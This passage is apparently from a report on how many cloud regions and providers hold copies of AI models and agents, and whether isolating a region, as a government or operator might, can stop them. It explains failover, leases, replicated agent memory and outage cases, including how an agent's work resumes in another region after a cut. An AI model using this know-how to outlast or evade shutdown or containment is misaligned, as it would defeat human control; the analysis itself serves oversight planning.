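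Isolating the synchronizer would be more disruptive, because no learner would receive shared updates. According to the algorithm, all four would keep training separately and become different models. But the idle chips in the test with *K* at 8 suggest that learners pause when an update is overdue, so the run might halt. No copy would disappear in either case. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, and the developer could probably start another from a checkpoint or from one of the learners' weights.

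The synchronizer may not be in one place, though. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, it consists of *M* parts, one for each learner, which combine their results. The design assumes that a learner's part keeps running when the learner fails. If the Frankfurt learner's part is also in Frankfurt, isolating the region removes both the learner and its part, and the other parts may be unable to complete the next update. The paper gives the locations of the learners in its 12-billion-parameter run but not of the synchronizer's parts, and it does not test this kind of failure.

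So isolating one learner's site could slow the run by a quarter or stall it, depending on details an outsider is unlikely to know. Either way, three other regions would have a nearly current copy of the model.

### What developers have disclosed

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many of their current models train in several regions. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across data centers as increasingly common, but its only two examples are Google's first Gemini model, from 2023, and INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained across three continents. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google did not disclose how many sites it used for Gemini or how far apart they were.

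OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *multicluster training*, but this doesn't show whether they were in different regions. The same notes quote a paper on the power use of large training jobs, which describes machines filling most of a data center or "even multiple datacenters in the same grid". Such data centers could be in one cloud region, as Meta's neighboring buildings probably are.

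Microsoft names OpenAI and its own AI teams among the users of the Fairwater network, but it does not name a particular model that trained in both states. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, lists both companies only as "likely" users of the Wisconsin site. Google has not announced that it trains its leading models with Decoupled DiLoCo. Douillard describes the conventional, tightly synchronized approach as highly effective for today's best models and presents the new method as preparation for larger ones.

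Technical limits are becoming a weaker reason to assume that a training run uses only one site. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports training a single small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on three public supercomputers that share neither a file system nor a network: LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a plan for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber and finds training on that scale technically feasible, though nobody is known to have built such a system.

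A developer that does its main training at one site may still send copies of the unfinished model to other regions, as happened during the reinforcement learning of Cursor's Composer 2. A government considering isolating a region would need the developer to disclose where each learner or data-parallel copy is, where the checkpoints go, and which regions have already received an earlier version.

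## In how many regions and clouds does a deployed model run?

A finished model is easier to copy than one still in training, and its developer usually has customers in many countries. Cloud providers publish long lists of regions where customers can use each model. For Claude Fable 5.1, which the American AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, AWS lists 33 commercial regions, from Virginia to Cape Town. Many of those regions may only pass requests on to chips somewhere else, so there may be fewer than 33 regions with a copy of the weights.

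### One request through Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for using models from many developers. Its cross-region inference can send a request made in one region to chips in another. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* calls these the source region and the destination region. An inference profile names a model and the destination regions that Bedrock may use for it.

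Suppose a German company wants Fable 5.1 to summarize a contract, and its software runs in Frankfurt:

1. The software sends the contract to Bedrock in Frankfurt, the source region, and names an inference profile.
2. Bedrock checks that the company's account may use the profile and the model.
3. Bedrock picks a destination from the profile, based on which regions have free capacity at that moment.
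4. Chips in the destination, perhaps Oregon, run the model on the contract, and the company receives the summary.
5. A log in Frankfurt records that Oregon did the work.

*Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* (Dickens) describes the same routing for OpenAI's models. The company never chooses Oregon, and Bedrock can use regions that the company has not switched on in its AWS account.

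Routing requests between regions is used day to day to make better use of scarce chips, though it can also matter after a failure. Suppose Virginia and Oregon can each handle 100 requests a second, and in one second 130 arrive in Virginia and 60 in Oregon. Without routing, Virginia would have to delay or refuse 30 requests, but with it, Oregon can take them.

This works only if chips in the destination region already hold the model's weights. Even a very long request is small compared with the weights. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, accepts up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That is about 4 megabytes of English. Copying the example model's weights to another region would usually take minutes or longer, but a user expects the answer to begin within seconds. Every region that actually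 answers requests therefore has at least one replica.

### In-region, geographic and global routing

Bedrock's customers can choose how far a request may travel. Microsoft offers similar choices in Foundry, its own service for using AI models:

| Where the request may be processed | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| In one region | In-Region | Standard or Regional Provisioned |
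| Within one larger area | Geographic | Data Zone |
| In any suitable region worldwide | Global | Global |

Google Cloud also lets customers choose between a global address for requests and addresses tied to particular regions.

The larger areas differ between providers. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists seven: the United States, Canada, the EU, Asia Pacific, Japan, Australia and India. Microsoft had two data zones in June 2026, for the United States and the EU, and has since added one for Asia Pacific.

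For shorter requests to GPT-6 Astra, both AWS and Microsoft charge $10 per million input tokens with global routing and $11 when processing must stay in the United States. Global routing gives the provider more freedom to use idle chips, which probably explains the discount.

AWS has given two descriptions of where global routing can send requests. *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* includes every commercial region, in a passage written when only one model had a global profile. The newer *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) limits the destinations to commercial regions where the model is available. The newer description is more plausible for a large model that needs dozens of scarce chips per copy, but it doesn't give the number of destinations.

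A customer can also forbid global routing. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* gives the access rules that block it for a whole organization. Such a rule changes where that organization's prompts go, but not where AWS keeps the model.

### Regions that send requests and regions that run the model

AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows how far the two counts can differ. Requests from any of the 33 commercial regions can go through the global profile. The US profile, which names its destinations, is much narrower. Requests from Virginia, Ohio or Oregon can go to any of those three regions, and requests from Northern California, central Canada or Calgary can go to the same three or stay where they started.

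It is unclear whether those last three regions run the model. Requests from Virginia never go to Northern California, even though it is in the same country as the three main destinations. That would be odd if Northern California had plenty of chips ready. It is safer to count only Virginia, Ohio and Oregon.

Europe has no geographic profile for Fable 5.1, so the German company's request has to use the global one. Frankfurt may have a copy of the model, but being on the list doesn't prove it. The list of 33 regions even includes Bahrain, despite the damage there from the Iranian strikes.

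In-region processing is better evidence of a copy. AWS promises that such a request never leaves the region, so chips there must be able to run the model. The table counts both kinds of region for five models on Bedrock, including AWS's two separate regions for the US government:

| Model | Regions that can send a request | Regions with in-region processing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 1 |
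| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 10 |

The number of source regions a model has is a poor guide to how many regions certainly run it. Kimi K2.5, an older model from Moonshot AI, has fewer than a third as many source regions as Fable 5.1, but far more regions that certainly run it. Claude Opus 5 has the same number of source regions as Fable 5.1, and AWS can process its requests entirely within Virginia, Stockholm, Ireland, Melbourne, Seoul, Mumbai or a US government region.

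The second count is a minimum. For Fable 5.1, it includes only a government region and omits the three destinations of the US profile. A provider may also run a model in many regions but prefer to treat the chips as one pool, without promising any customer a particular location.

The lists also change quickly. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 17 source regions, and in-region processing only in Oregon. AWS's overview of all models, which also covers later releases, lists 31 source regions for the model and adds in-region processing in Virginia. AWS may have added the 14 source regions without adding any copies of the model, but in-region processing in Virginia requires a copy there.

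Microsoft's lists need the same caution, partly because of a difference in terms. In Foundry, a "deployment" is a customer's own entry point to a model, with a home region and a payment plan, rather than a set of machines with the weights loaded. In June 2026, Microsoft listed these regions for GPT-5.5, then a new OpenAI model:

- 6 for global deployments with payment by use
- 16 for data-zone deployments
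- at least 21 for global deployments with reserved capacity

These counts show where a customer could set up an entry point under each plan. They can't all be counts of the places that ran GPT-5.5, since the model was the same in each case. The older GPT-5.4 had 28 regions in the first category, and that number has the same limitation.

Microsoft's single-region option gave firmer evidence at the time. It covered 16 regions for a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, eight for GPT-5.1 from a year later, and none for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Newer models may run in fewer places, or Microsoft may have stopped promising to keep requests in one region. The second explanation has some support, because Timewell, a Japanese website, quotes newer wording from Microsoft that allows requests under the standard plan to move between regions within one geography. Under those terms, a region's inclusion on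 the single-region list would no longer prove that it has a copy.

### The same model on several clouds

Counting regions at one provider can still miss most of the copies, because developers sell the same model through several companies. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, are typical:

| Where customers can get it | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own platform | Yes | Yes |
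| Amazon Bedrock: source regions | 33 commercial, 2 government | 31 commercial |
| Amazon Bedrock: regions that run it, at a minimum | Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and a US government region | Virginia and Oregon |
| Microsoft Foundry | Offers Anthropic's models | Global and US data zone |
| Google Cloud | Offers Anthropic's models | Not among the clouds OpenAI named at launch |

GPT-6 Astra runs in at least three regions on two clouds: Virginia and Oregon on AWS, and at least one US region on Azure, which the US data zone requires. The true number is probably higher. Ohio is likely another, because Bedrock sends requests there for the slightly older GPT-5.6 models, and the count leaves out any other sites that OpenAI uses for its own services.

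This spread is fairly new for OpenAI. Its main commercial models were already on Azure when AWS made two of them generally available on Bedrock on June 1, 2026, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI included both clouds in its launch plan for GPT-6 Astra, saying the model would reach customers through them and its own programming interface within days. AWS opened it to customers on September 8, and by September 14 it was available to all Azure customers, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

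Anthropic sells its models even more widely, through its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft lists the Claude models among those from partners. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 through two services, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. For the earlier Fable 5, AWS (2026) explains that Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS's infrastructure, while Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS. A customer who loses access through one service may therefore still reach the same model through the other, although the two could run in some of the same buildings.

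Regions of one provider share an owner and much of their software, while different providers have separate owners, staff and administrative systems. An order to AWS therefore doesn't affect a copy at Microsoft. Finding every copy would mean asking each company separately, or asking the developer, which presumably knows which companies it has given the weights to.

A count can also include the same place twice. For example, a company may buy access from a reseller that passes the company's requests to Microsoft. The reseller has its own website and price list, but the model still runs on Microsoft's machines.

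### What data-residency rules add

Some customers must keep certain data inside a country or group of countries. A hospital, for example, might have to process patients' records within the EU. Such data-residency rules apply to the prompts and answers, but usually not to the model. Copies of the weights can also be stored in Virginia and Singapore, as long as the hospital's requests don't go there.

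Rules about where data is stored can also have different effects from rules about where it is processed. With a global deployment, Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography but may process prompts in any region where the model is available. This lets a customer use a model on another continent if only the storage, and not the processing, has to be local.

Rules on where data is processed tend to increase the number of copies. A developer could otherwise serve the whole world from a few large sites, with a delay of a fraction of a second for distant users, but under these rules it must run the model inside the area or give up those customers. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced that Bedrock could process requests to two of the GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, entirely within India, for customers whose regulators require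 it. Bedrock routes these requests between Mumbai and Hyderabad. At least one of those regions must run the models, and probably both do, since the routing is meant to share capacity.

If a provider promises processing inside each of *n* areas that don't overlap, it must therefore run the model in at least *n* regions. GPT-5.6 Terra has a US profile and an Indian one on Bedrock, so it runs in at least two AWS regions. A model offered in all three of Microsoft's data zones must run in at least three Azure regions. Microsoft added the Asia-Pacific zone in July 2026 so that customers there could use leading OpenAI models while keeping the processing within Asia-Pacific.

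The actual number can be close to the minimum, because a data-residency promise doesn't require a copy in every region of an area. As of May 2026, Microsoft's EU data zone covered regions in nine countries, from Spain to Poland. Microsoft could in principle answer every request from all nine at a single site in Sweden. But if demand suddenly exceeded that site's capacity, Microsoft couldn't send the excess outside the zone without breaking the promise.

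Newer models seem to reach the EU after the United States. At launch, GPT-6 Astra had only global and US options on Azure. EUrouter, an AI services vendor, already lists the later GPT-6.2 Astra in the EU data zone on its page *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*. If the listing is accurate, at least one Azure region in the zone runs that model.

### Open-weight models

Someone could in principle list every copy of a model held only by its developer and a few cloud companies, but not every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and copy them again.

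Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has been in this position since November 4, 2026, when its weights became public. Downloading the 1.4 TB compressed version over a 1 Gbps connection, which many offices and some homes have, would take:

1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

Download counts would not give the number of copies either. A company may download the model once and load it onto a thousand machines, while an automated testing system may download it every night and delete it each morning. Someone can also pass the files on by hard drive, which no website would record.

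Running Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder than storing it, because the weights alone fill the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many more people can therefore keep a copy than can run it at full size. The stored copies still matter, because their owners can rent suitable chips later.

Commercial hosting gives a rough idea of how widely open-weight models run. EUrouter advertises access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, while AWS's overview lists two of its predecessors instead. One of these, Kimi K2.5, has in-region processing in ten AWS regions across eight countries: three regions in the United States and one each in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Australia, Indonesia and Brazil. These figures cover only one model on one host, and any other company with enough chips can set up its own service.

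AWS lists the newer Kimi K3 more like a closed model. Customers can call it from 32 regions, but AWS offers no in-region processing for it, and its geographic options cover only North America and India. This is some evidence of how AWS manages its chips, but very little evidence of how many copies of Kimi K3 exist.

### Models in few places

New models often start in a few regions. When OpenAI's models reached Bedrock in June 2026, GPT-5.5 was available only in Ohio, and GPT-5.4 only in Ohio and Oregon, as Channy Yun wrote on AWS's news blog. By late August, customers could call the GPT-5.6 models from more than 25 regions. Most of that increase may not have involved new copies, because on August 17 AWS had introduced cross-region inference for OpenAI's models, which allows a region to be listed even if it has no suitable chips.

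Even in June, when Bedrock ran GPT-5.5 only in Ohio, Microsoft was selling it in both its US and EU data zones, so at least two Azure regions had it too. Looking at a single cloud can therefore understate how widely a model is deployed.

Anthropic's Fable 5 started in two Bedrock regions, Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that US export controls took the model off Bedrock from June 12 to July 1, 2026. AWS's later overview lists in-region processing in Virginia but no longer in Stockholm. Requests from Stockholm now need global routing, so it's no longer clear whether the model runs there.

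Restricting who may use a model does not necessarily limit where it runs. AWS offered Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity and the life sciences at the time, only as a limited preview, because the same skills can help attackers. On Bedrock, it is available only in Virginia. But customers can call the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the same 33 commercial regions as Fable 5.1. A single approved customer with offices on three continents could be enough reason to run a restricted model in several regions.

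Models that a developer uses only internally are the most likely to be kept in just one or two places. Serving a few thousand employees takes far fewer chips than serving the public, the staff may all be on one continent, and a developer worried about theft has a reason to keep the weights at as few sites as possible. But the developer may also keep a backup in another region, or run the model wherever it has idle chips. Cloud providers don't list these models, because customers can't call them, so an outsider has no public list from which to work out even a minimum number of locations and would have to rely on what the developer discloses.

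## What happens to the work when a region is lost?

If every machine in Frankfurt stopped responding, the developer in the example would still have its model in Virginia and Singapore. But the Frankfurt machines would have been answering customers, running agents and working through queues of jobs. Much of that work could restart in the other two regions within minutes, possibly without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers use the term "failover" for shifting work to other machines or regions when some stop responding.

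### Failover, step by step

Suppose the developer has set up Virginia to take over from Frankfurt. A typical failover goes like this:

1. A monitoring program outside Frankfurt sends the deployment there a small test request, or health check, every few seconds. After several failures in a row, it marks Frankfurt as unhealthy.
2. New requests go to Virginia instead. One way to do this is to change the internet's address records, so that the name customers' software uses now leads to machines in Virginia.
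3. Requests that Frankfurt was handling fail. Customers' software usually sends them again, and this time they reach Virginia.
4. If a database has a copy in Virginia, that copy starts accepting changes.
5. Longer jobs wait in a queue, and a program that takes one gets it only for a limited time, called a lease. A program in Frankfurt that falls silent can't renew its lease, so the queue offers the job to a program in Virginia, which continues from the last saved state.

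The first two steps are quick. If health checks run every *t* seconds, the monitor needs *k* failures, and customers' computers remember an old address for up to *c* seconds, then:

time to redirect requests ≈ k × t + c

With a check every 10 seconds, three failures and a 60-second memory, that is about 90 seconds.

Long jobs lose some progress. If a job saves its state every *T* minutes and each save takes *L* minutes to reach the other region, a cut at a random moment costs:

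average loss = T/2 + L

worst loss = T + L

A job that saves every 10 minutes, with a one-minute delay in copying, loses 6 minutes of work on average and 11 at worst.

Many companies have only part of this setup. A cheaper plan is to keep backups in a second region and have an engineer start new machines there after a disaster, which can take hours or days.

### Why a deliberate cut looks like an outage

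Monitoring software in Virginia can detect a failure in Frankfurt only through the replies it receives. A fire, a power failure and a government order to unplug the cables all stop those replies. Unless someone has configured the software to handle a government-ordered disconnection differently, it will respond as it would to a fire.

The Iranian strikes on AWS's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 show how little the cause matters at this stage. The first update on AWS's public health dashboard (AWS, 2026), about twenty minutes after the strike, mentioned only issues with AWS services in the region, and later ones described a "localized power issue". Within about an hour and 40 minutes, AWS had steered most services' traffic away from the damaged zone. AWS didn't tell customers that objects had struck the building until more than three hours after that. Customers learned that the objects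 were drones about a day and a half after the strike, when Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported AWS's first confirmation.

Health signals can also fail while the machines are fine. On the night of November 11, 2026, a fault in AWS's Tokyo region delayed or lost the health data for machines in one zone. Machines already running there were unaffected, but alarms switched to "insufficient data". Some customers had set their alarms to treat that as an emergency. AWS told customers to rely on their own measurements. An automatic system that treated missing data as failure could have moved work off healthy machines.

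An isolated region would be a more extreme version of this. Every monitor outside it would report its machines as down, even if they were all healthy. The operator can prevent the work from moving, but cutting Frankfurt's cables isn't enough. It also has to act on the other regions, for example by pausing the job queue and taking the model's other deployments out of service.

### What moves and what stays behind

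Whether a piece of work survives outside the region depends mainly on whether a usable copy of its state had left before the cut:

| What was in Frankfurt | After a cut, in other regions | Inside Frankfurt, if the machines keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Other replicas work as before | Still loaded and usable |
| New requests from outside | Go to another deployment | Stop arriving |
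| Requests in progress | Fail, then usually start again | May finish, but the answer can't get out |
| Jobs in a queue that other regions can reach | Restart from the last saved state | May continue as duplicates |
| A database copied to other regions | Continues, perhaps without the last changes | May continue separately or refuse changes |
| Data held only in memory | Unavailable | Survives until the machine restarts |
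| Files stored only in Frankfurt | Unavailable | Intact |

The last two rows describe stranded data, which nobody outside the region can use until the links return. If the region burns down instead, the data is lost for good. On the first day, the two situations can look the same from outside.

Some of the lost data is easy to replace. While a model works through a conversation, the chips store intermediate results for the text so far, so they don't have to reprocess all of it for each new word. These results can take up many gigabytes, and operators often don't copy them to another region. But if Virginia has the text of the conversation, its chips can recalculate them in seconds or minutes.

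### An agent with a copied memory

Suppose a German manufacturer has an agent reading 400 supplier contracts and emailing every supplier whose contract lacks a certain clause. The program that runs the agent and the deployment it calls are both in Frankfurt. The agent's memory is kept in a database, which holds the list of contracts, its notes on each one and a record of the emails it has sent. The manufacturer has set the database to copy every change to Virginia, which normally takes about a second. The contracts and the agent's passwords are in both regions, and the job queue is in Virginia.

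At noon, someone cuts Frankfurt's links just after the agent has emailed the supplier of contract 212. The email got out, but the note recording it did not.

Within five minutes the agent's lease runs out, and the queue in Virginia offers the job to a program there. The program opens the local copy of the database, finds 211 contracts marked as finished, and gives the notes to the model in Virginia. The weights are identical and the notes describe the task, so the new agent continues in much the same way from contract 212, whose supplier gets a second email. Programmers can prevent such repeats by giving every action a number that the receiving system checks, but ordinary email has no reliable check of this kind.

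Everything the agent needed to run in Virginia, including a copy of the model, had arrived there before noon, most of it days or weeks earlier. So even an instant and complete cut at noon came too late to confine the agent to Frankfurt.

Meanwhile, the original agent still has electricity, the model and its own copy of the database. Its next steps depend largely on how the database handles a lost connection.

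Some databases let each region accept changes on its own and reconcile them later. In that case the agent in Frankfurt can go on to contract 213 and beyond, although its emails can't leave. Two agents with the same history are now each working through the same list. When the links return, the database has to merge the two agents' notes. A common rule is to keep the newer change to each entry, which may discard work from either side. If the mail server in Frankfurt has queued undelivered messages, it may also send dozens of duplicates at once.

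Other databases accept a change only after a majority of the copies have confirmed it. With *n* copies, a majority is:

⌊n/2⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down, so with three copies, in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, each change needs two confirmations. Virginia and Singapore can still confirm each other's changes, but the isolated Frankfurt copy has only its own confirmation. Its changes fail, and the agent there gets stuck when it next tries to save its progress. A carefully written program would also stop once it couldn't renew its lease.

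Engineers use majority votes and leases to keep two programs from doing the same job. If a government deliberately isolates a region, these safeguards may stop the agent inside it, as the government intended, but they also help the agent in Virginia take over cleanly.

The number of real agents with a copied memory is unknown. Copying takes planning and costs money. An agent whose notes exist only in Frankfurt would have to restart the contracts from the beginning if that region were lost. Companies are most likely to pay for copying for agents that do important work, and those may well be the agents a government would most want to stop.

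### More than eight months of disruption in the Gulf

The strikes on AWS's data centers are the best recent test of what happens when a cloud region is lost. AWS has three zones in the United Arab Emirates and three in Bahrain. The dashboard gives this sequence, here in UAE time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, about 4:30 PM | Objects strike one UAE zone, and the fire department cuts its power |
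| March 1, about 6:10 PM | AWS has steered most services' traffic to the other zones |
| March 2, about 10 AM | A second UAE zone and one zone in Bahrain have power failures |
| March 2, about 6:20 PM | AWS advises customers to restore from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe |
| April | A second zone in Bahrain fails, and the whole region becomes unavailable |
| April 30 | AWS expects repairs in both regions to take several months |
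| September 15 | AWS gives up on data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain |
| Mid-November | Both regions are still disrupted |

In May, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year. By mid-November, the disruption had lasted more than eight months.

Failover between zones mostly worked after the first strike. AWS's object storage kept operating normally, and customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected, according to AWS. But some networking commands failed for hours, and new machines took longer to start because so many customers wanted space in the remaining two zones.

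About 17 hours later, the second UAE zone failed. The storage service can survive the complete loss of one zone but not two, so errors rose sharply. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged third zone, where existing machines kept running. By March 3, customers could store new files and read them back, but many files from before the strikes were still unavailable because reading them depended on repairs to the damaged buildings.

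On March 1, AWS suggested using other zones or another region. As the damage grew, it recommended on the morning of March 2 that customers move to another region. The software company Red Hat runs a service for customers on AWS. Its *AWS Outage* (2026) shows that it was still telling them to use another zone almost seven hours after AWS had recommended leaving the region and reported that nobody could start machines there. About four hours later, Red Hat repeated AWS's advice to recover in other regions.

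### How many customers moved?

Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday. The news site EnterpriseAM also moved to another AWS location, but found data missing there and restored it by hand from computers in its own office.

Whisper Security's *AWS Middle East Infrastructure Disruption* (2026) gives the most detailed early count, based on a scan of 30,910 internet domains whose addresses had been in the affected parts of AWS's network. On March 3, about 54% of them responded, counting error messages as responses. The scan found that 8,301 domains (27%) had moved to a new address, though not all of those worked. Another 11,273 were unreachable and still pointed to their old address, so their owners had apparently not switched to a backup elsewhere.

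Most of the domains that moved stayed in the UAE or Bahrain, mainly on new addresses that AWS had set up there. The share was 83% in the scan's breakdown by location, while a second breakdown implies about 69%. Depending on which figure is right, between 4.5% and 8.5% of all the domains had left the two countries after two days. The scan is rough evidence, since a security vendor did it in a hurry and a domain isn't the same as a customer, but it suggests that automatic failover to another region was uncommon.

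The share rose over the following weeks. By early April, Amazon reported that "a large number" of customers were operating from other parts of the world. In September, AWS said that most customers in the UAE had re-established operations in other regions, and that most customers in Bahrain had moved before the Bahrain region became unavailable. AWS has not published a number or percentage.

Only one zone in AWS's Bahrain region failed in March, so for several weeks customers could still copy their data out of the damaged region. People in an isolated region would not have that option. AWS published a simple script for setting up replication. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports an internal memo in which Amazon told its teams to shrink their services to "the minimal footprint required to support customer migration". Customers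 who waited until the second zone failed had to rely on whatever they had already copied.

Data-residency laws prevented some customers who wanted to leave the region from doing so. Christian also lists three large Emirati banks among the companies with outages. The banks' problems affected people who knew nothing about AWS regions.

### Did AI models stay available?

Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, was new in both places. It opened in the UAE in September 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now available in the Middle East (UAE) Region*, 2025) and in Bahrain two months later (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions*, 2025). AWS added five of Anthropic's Claude models there in February 2026, shortly before the strikes (Basudan, *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models*).

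Customers in the Gulf used the Claude models through global routing, which let chips in other parts of the world process their requests, so many copies still worked after the strikes. But a request still had to enter through Bedrock in the UAE or Bahrain, and AWS lists Bedrock as disrupted in both regions. A customer whose software called only the local entry point probably had errors or no service, even though the model was running normally elsewhere, such as in Europe.

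Customers whose applications still worked could simply change the region in their software's settings to send requests to the same models on Bedrock elsewhere. Their own data was harder to replace. According to the same AWS post, under global routing, usage logs, saved settings and knowledge bases (collections of a customer's documents that a model can search) stay only in the region where the request starts. A company with a knowledge base in Bahrain and no copy elsewhere could still use Claude, but Claude could no longer search those documents.

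So the models remain available when a region is lost, but many customers lose the local service. This conclusion is based on how Bedrock is built and on its dashboard status. No published incident report gives the number of failed AI requests or describes what happened to an agent that moved.

This is close to the worst combination for a government that wants to stop a model. When two regions were badly damaged, nearby companies lost some of their service and data, while the weights remained available to anyone who could send a request from elsewhere.

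### When a local fault spreads

Chan (2026) observed in *Iran's revenge* that the physical damage in the Gulf caused only local and limited disruption, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had spread around the world. Regions can be far apart and still depend on the same software, records or accounts, and two large outages in 2025 started with such a shared dependency.

AWS's Virginia region had an outage in October 2025 because two automatic programs conflicted while updating the address records of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. One was delayed and replaced a newer set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database's regional address empty. The database was intact, but software couldn't find it for almost three hours.

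The outage was a fairly direct test of the agent's copied database. According to AWS's summary, customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using those copies, but changes took much longer than usual to travel to and from Virginia. An agent like the manufacturer's could therefore have continued elsewhere, though with a larger gap in its notes.

Health checks then made things worse. Later that morning, AWS was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had fully propagated, so checks on them alternately failed and succeeded even when the machines were healthy. The load balancers, which distribute requests across machines, kept removing working capacity and putting it back. Engineers solved this a few hours after the trouble began by switching off automatic failover for the load-balancing service. This shows that operators can turn off failover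 during an emergency, at least for a single service in one region.

Some effects reached other regions. Redshift, an AWS service for analyzing data, looked up certain users through a system in Virginia, even when the customer's data was on another continent. Those users couldn't run queries anywhere until the Virginia system recovered. AWS called this a defect. The support website failed over to another region as planned, but received bad account information and blocked legitimate customers.

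Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, spread much faster. Google has a system that checks whether each request is allowed and whether the customer is within its usage limits. Two weeks before the outage, engineers had added a new kind of limit check to it. They installed the new code one region at a time, the usual precaution, but nothing triggered the faulty part until June 12, when someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in region after region.

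According to Google's incident report, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty part everywhere within about 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered fairly quickly. In a large region in Iowa, so many copies of the checking system restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage affected many products, including Google's services for AI models. Machines that customers had already started kept running throughout.

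Here the copies in other regions gave no protection, because they all executed the same bad instruction. This is a real example of how a shared cause of failure limits the benefit of extra replicas, although the incident cut off access to the services and did not destroy any weights.

Deliberately isolating a region that other regions depend on could also cause trouble far away, much of it for customers with no connection to the model. Isolating Virginia might stop people around the world from changing their AWS accounts, including people trying to shut something down. Isolating a smaller region such as Stockholm would probably have fewer such effects, but providers don't always know about these dependencies in advance, as with the Redshift defect.

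### What burned in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while workers were moving backup batteries. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 government systems. The shutdown of the center took hundreds more offline, including postal banking and a widely used digital identity service.

The first official count was 647 systems. The inventory was kept on an internal system in the same building, which had also gone down. About two weeks later, after restoring that system, the government raised the count to 709. Anyone trying to find every copy of a model could have the same problem if the only complete list is in the region they have just cut off.

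The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept working files. It had no copy at another site, so all 858 TB were lost in the fire. Officials said the system was too large and slow for external backups. Other government systems in Daejeon had backups, and some final versions of documents survived because officials had also filed them in a separate approval system.

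The explanation about size is only partly convincing. Copying 858 TB over a 10 Gbps connection would take:

858 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 686,400 seconds, or about 8 days

After the first copy, the government would have had to send only the changes. The storage equipment may have been too slow to supply data at that rate, but even a tenth of that rate would have produced the first copy in about 80 days. Cost and priorities probably mattered more than any technical limit.

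G-Drive was also far larger than a model. Its 858 TB could hold 429 copies of the example model's 2 TB weights. A developer that has spent heavily on training has strong reason to pay for one more copy of the weights in another city. The data most at risk in a fire like Daejeon's is bulky, constantly changing data that belongs to individual users, such as drafts, logs and an agent's unsaved notes.

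### How a deliberate cut would differ

In Daejeon and in the damaged Gulf zones, the machines lost power, so the work inside stopped. But after a deliberate cut, the deployment could stay in use inside the region, and an agent could keep using local tools. The failures in Virginia and at Google are closer to a deliberate cut because most existing machines kept running, but both regions' links to the outside stayed up and engineers could still send commands.

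Facebook's accidental outage in 2021 came closer to a true isolation, because the machines still had power but their network links were down. However, it left no region to take over the work. None of these events involved an isolated region that kept running, healthy copies in other regions, and failover between them. Any account of how today's agents would behave in that situation is therefore a prediction based on the software's design.

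After an accident, engineers want the old machines back as soon as possible, but reconnecting them after a deliberate cut could be risky. Restoring Frankfurt's links would allow saved-up messages to leave, expired jobs to request new leases, and the database there to send its changes to Virginia. If the operator made the cut because it suspected an agent or intruder, these changes could carry that agent's or intruder's instructions into a healthy region. The operator would need to inspect or wipe the machines before reconnecting them.

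Unlike a drone strike, a planned cut gives the operator time to prepare. The operator can pause the queues, turn off failover and cancel the agent's passwords in the other regions before disconnecting Frankfurt. If the operator disconnects Frankfurt first, with the settings in the example, requests could reach Virginia 90 seconds after the cut and the agent could be working again within five minutes.

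## How much does isolating one region achieve?

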